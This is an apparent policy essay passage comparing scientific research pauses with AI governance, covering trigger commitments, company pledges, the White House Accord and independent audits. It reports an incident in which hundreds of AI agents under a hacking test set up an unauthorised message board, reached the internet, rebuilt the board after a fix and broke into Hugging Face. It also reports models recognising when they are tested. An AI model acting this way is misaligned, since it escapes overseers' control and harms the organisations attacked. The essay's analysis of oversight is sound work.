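| | Recombinant DNA | Pathogen research | Mirror-image bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for it | Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, July 1974 | The US government, October 2014 | 38 scientists, December 2024 |
| What it restricted | Some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms | Federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Creating the bacteria, or funding work with that aim |
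| How it ended | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar, California, February 1975 | Case-by-case government review, December 2017 | It has no end date |
| What people learned | The feared harms did not appear, and regulators later relaxed the rules | Experts could compare experiments but not agree on the absolute risk | Scientists can object before anyone is able to do the work |

The 1974 pause held until the Asilomar meeting. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the scientists calling for restraint were themselves giving something up, and they had a date for settling the matter. The meeting was narrower than its reputation suggests, because the organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. We can't tell from the good safety record afterwards whether the rules prevented accidents or the danger was small to begin with.

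The 2014 pause followed the accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and covered only work with US federal money. It stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions. The same process produced Gryphon's risk analysis. It ended with a procedure for approving projects, which left the dispute unsettled and was not very open. In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that officials had approved disputed bird flu work without announcing it. In May 2025, more than seven years after the pause ended, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous research of this kind.

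Mirror-image bacteria do not exist yet, and the 38 scientists thought they were at least a decade away. Many of the molecules in living things could come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A bacterium built from the opposite set might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists, some of whom had hoped to make such cells, asked others not to unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not object to work on individual mirror-image molecules with medical uses.

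In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The scientists' call is still open in 2026, and it depends on researchers and funders choosing to follow it. It comes at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is easier to control and no company has a product to defend. But nobody can test the danger directly at this stage, so the case rests on theory.

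*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have generally managed risks from research better than risks from diffuse technologies with loosely defined uses. Advanced AI has features of both. Only a few companies train the leading models, just as only a few laboratories spliced genes in 1974. But those companies also have customers and investors waiting for the next model.

### Trigger commitments

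A trigger commitment is a promise made in advance to take a stated action if a stated warning sign is observed. It needs a way to measure the sign and somebody to verify whether it has appeared. Someone who calls for a pause usually has to win an argument about the risk first, and a trigger commitment avoids some of that argument.

The Colorado River's rules require further consultation if Lake Mead runs low. This requirement has most of the features of a trigger commitment, and anyone can check the water level. NASA's constraint on shuttle launches also looked like a trigger commitment, but the booster manager kept waiving it.

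People who disagree about a risk can still agree in advance on a warning sign that would trigger a pause. If a sceptic sees a 1 percent chance that the sign will appear, agreeing to a $1 billion pause has an expected cost of only $10 million. A worried colleague expects the pause to be needed and wants a written commitment to it.

The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to build safeguards. Suppose an AI system's ability at some dangerous task doubles every four months, and adequate safeguards take eight months to build. The company must start building them by the time the system reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. If it waits until the system reaches the dangerous level, the system will be at four times that level when the safeguards are ready.

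AI companies have adopted voluntary promises of this kind, often called if-then commitments. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that nobody can reliably confirm when one has been crossed. Even a company's own measurements may be unreliable, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which severely limits its ability to judge their safety.

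A company can also withdraw the promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company replaced this promise in February 2026 with published safety goals against which it grades itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His reasoning is plausible, since a pause by one developer might only give the lead to a less careful one. But the same reasoning applies to every important promise a company makes alone, because the promises that matter are the ones that put it at a disadvantage.

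### The Hugging Face incident

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had deliberately applied fewer safeguards than it does in the versions its customers use. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume, but the leaders of that response did not know what the internal team had seen in May. Within days the agents had rebuilt their message board.

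OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI therefore had a warning sign and a way to measure it, but no rule for what to do in response.

OpenAI has since written a rule for pausing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good trigger because staff must stop if they are unsure. The night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, worried engineers had to persuade managers to delay. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI's own staff judge whether the alert was false.

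OpenAI also paused a form of training on the latest models it planned to release. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the pause lasted a little over two weeks for one of them, GPT-6 Astra. In late August, OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether a later restart was justified.

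### Company heads call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to take the time they needed to make models safe, but did not propose stopping training altogether.

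Amodei set out three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, and Business Standard reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei too.

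Agreement among rivals is some evidence that the worry is sincere, but it does not slow the companies down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down but fears losing customers and investors if it does so alone. This is also a version of the unilateralist's curse with self-interest added, since the company least worried about the risk sets the pace for the others.

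The companies' responses were mixed. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, and explained that its call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. Dagens PS reported that OpenAI had halted the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share-offer filing that Anthropic would admit the evaluators but would not slow down alone.

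Governments were no more supportive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself at all, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. That is a fair reason to want someone else to set the pace, but it does not show that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

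### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a sharp AI-driven acceleration of progress. In its amended share-offer filing of 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its finding that the pace had doubled.

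Acting on an expectation can give a company time to respond that it might not have if it waited to observe runaway progress, as in the example of safeguards that take eight months to build. But others can't easily check an expectation. A company could announce the crossing early to look responsible, or delay the announcement by forecasting slower progress. Even the announcement was easy to misread. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* told readers that the company might soon reach the threshold and had not found that any current model was past it.

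Anthropic was clearer about the sign than about what it would do in response. It said it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control over the development of new models. It had released two new models the day before the filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A trigger based on expectations would be more useful if the company published its forecast, the threshold, and what it will stop doing once the threshold is crossed.

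### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In June Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports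 that Trump called it morally binding.

The Accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December, when the companies agreed to these:

| Date | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

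The tentative wording about the board comes from a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Dates are an improvement, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. But the Accord names no test result that would require a company to stop training or hold back a model, so it is not a trigger commitment. It also does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting quite different standards.

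### What an outside checker needs

An auditor first needs enough access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited the researchers back after they pointed out gaps in their data. They received more than 1,000 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so many that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

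The visit showed that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, rather than the one or two people had previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But its agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the warnings missed in May comes from OpenAI alone. METR has since proposed that companies log all such incidents and allow deeper investigation of the worst, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes. If outsiders could read these logs, they would be much more likely to notice warnings that a company had missed.

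Independence is harder to arrange than access. A checker that needs a company's goodwill for its next visit has a reason to be gentle, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for its experiments. It still depended on being invited. METR says it worried about discouraging companies from admitting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

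Auditors have a stronger reason to report favorably when the company they check is paying them. In a 2013 paper, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so biased audits of AI models would probably be harder to catch.

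Under the Accord each company hires its own auditor, and that choice can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five firms has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, a company that consults all five has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one firm that misses the flaw, and it can then hire that firm. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, with the most optimistic auditor in place of the most optimistic laboratory.

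The right to edit an assessor's report matters as much as the right to choose the assessor. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could say whether the removals mattered. METR said that none was important to its conclusions, apart from those it noted in the text. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had similar terms, but heavy redactions left readers able to check far less. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so the public has even less information unless the company chooses to publish.

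Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike the evaluators, a bank supervisor works for the state, can demand documents, and keeps her access when the bank dislikes her findings. Governments could give AI auditors some of the same protection by assigning them to companies, paying them from a fund that all the companies pay into, and guaranteeing their right to publish a summary that the company cannot edit. Governments would still have to decide who can order a company to stop when an auditor finds something serious.
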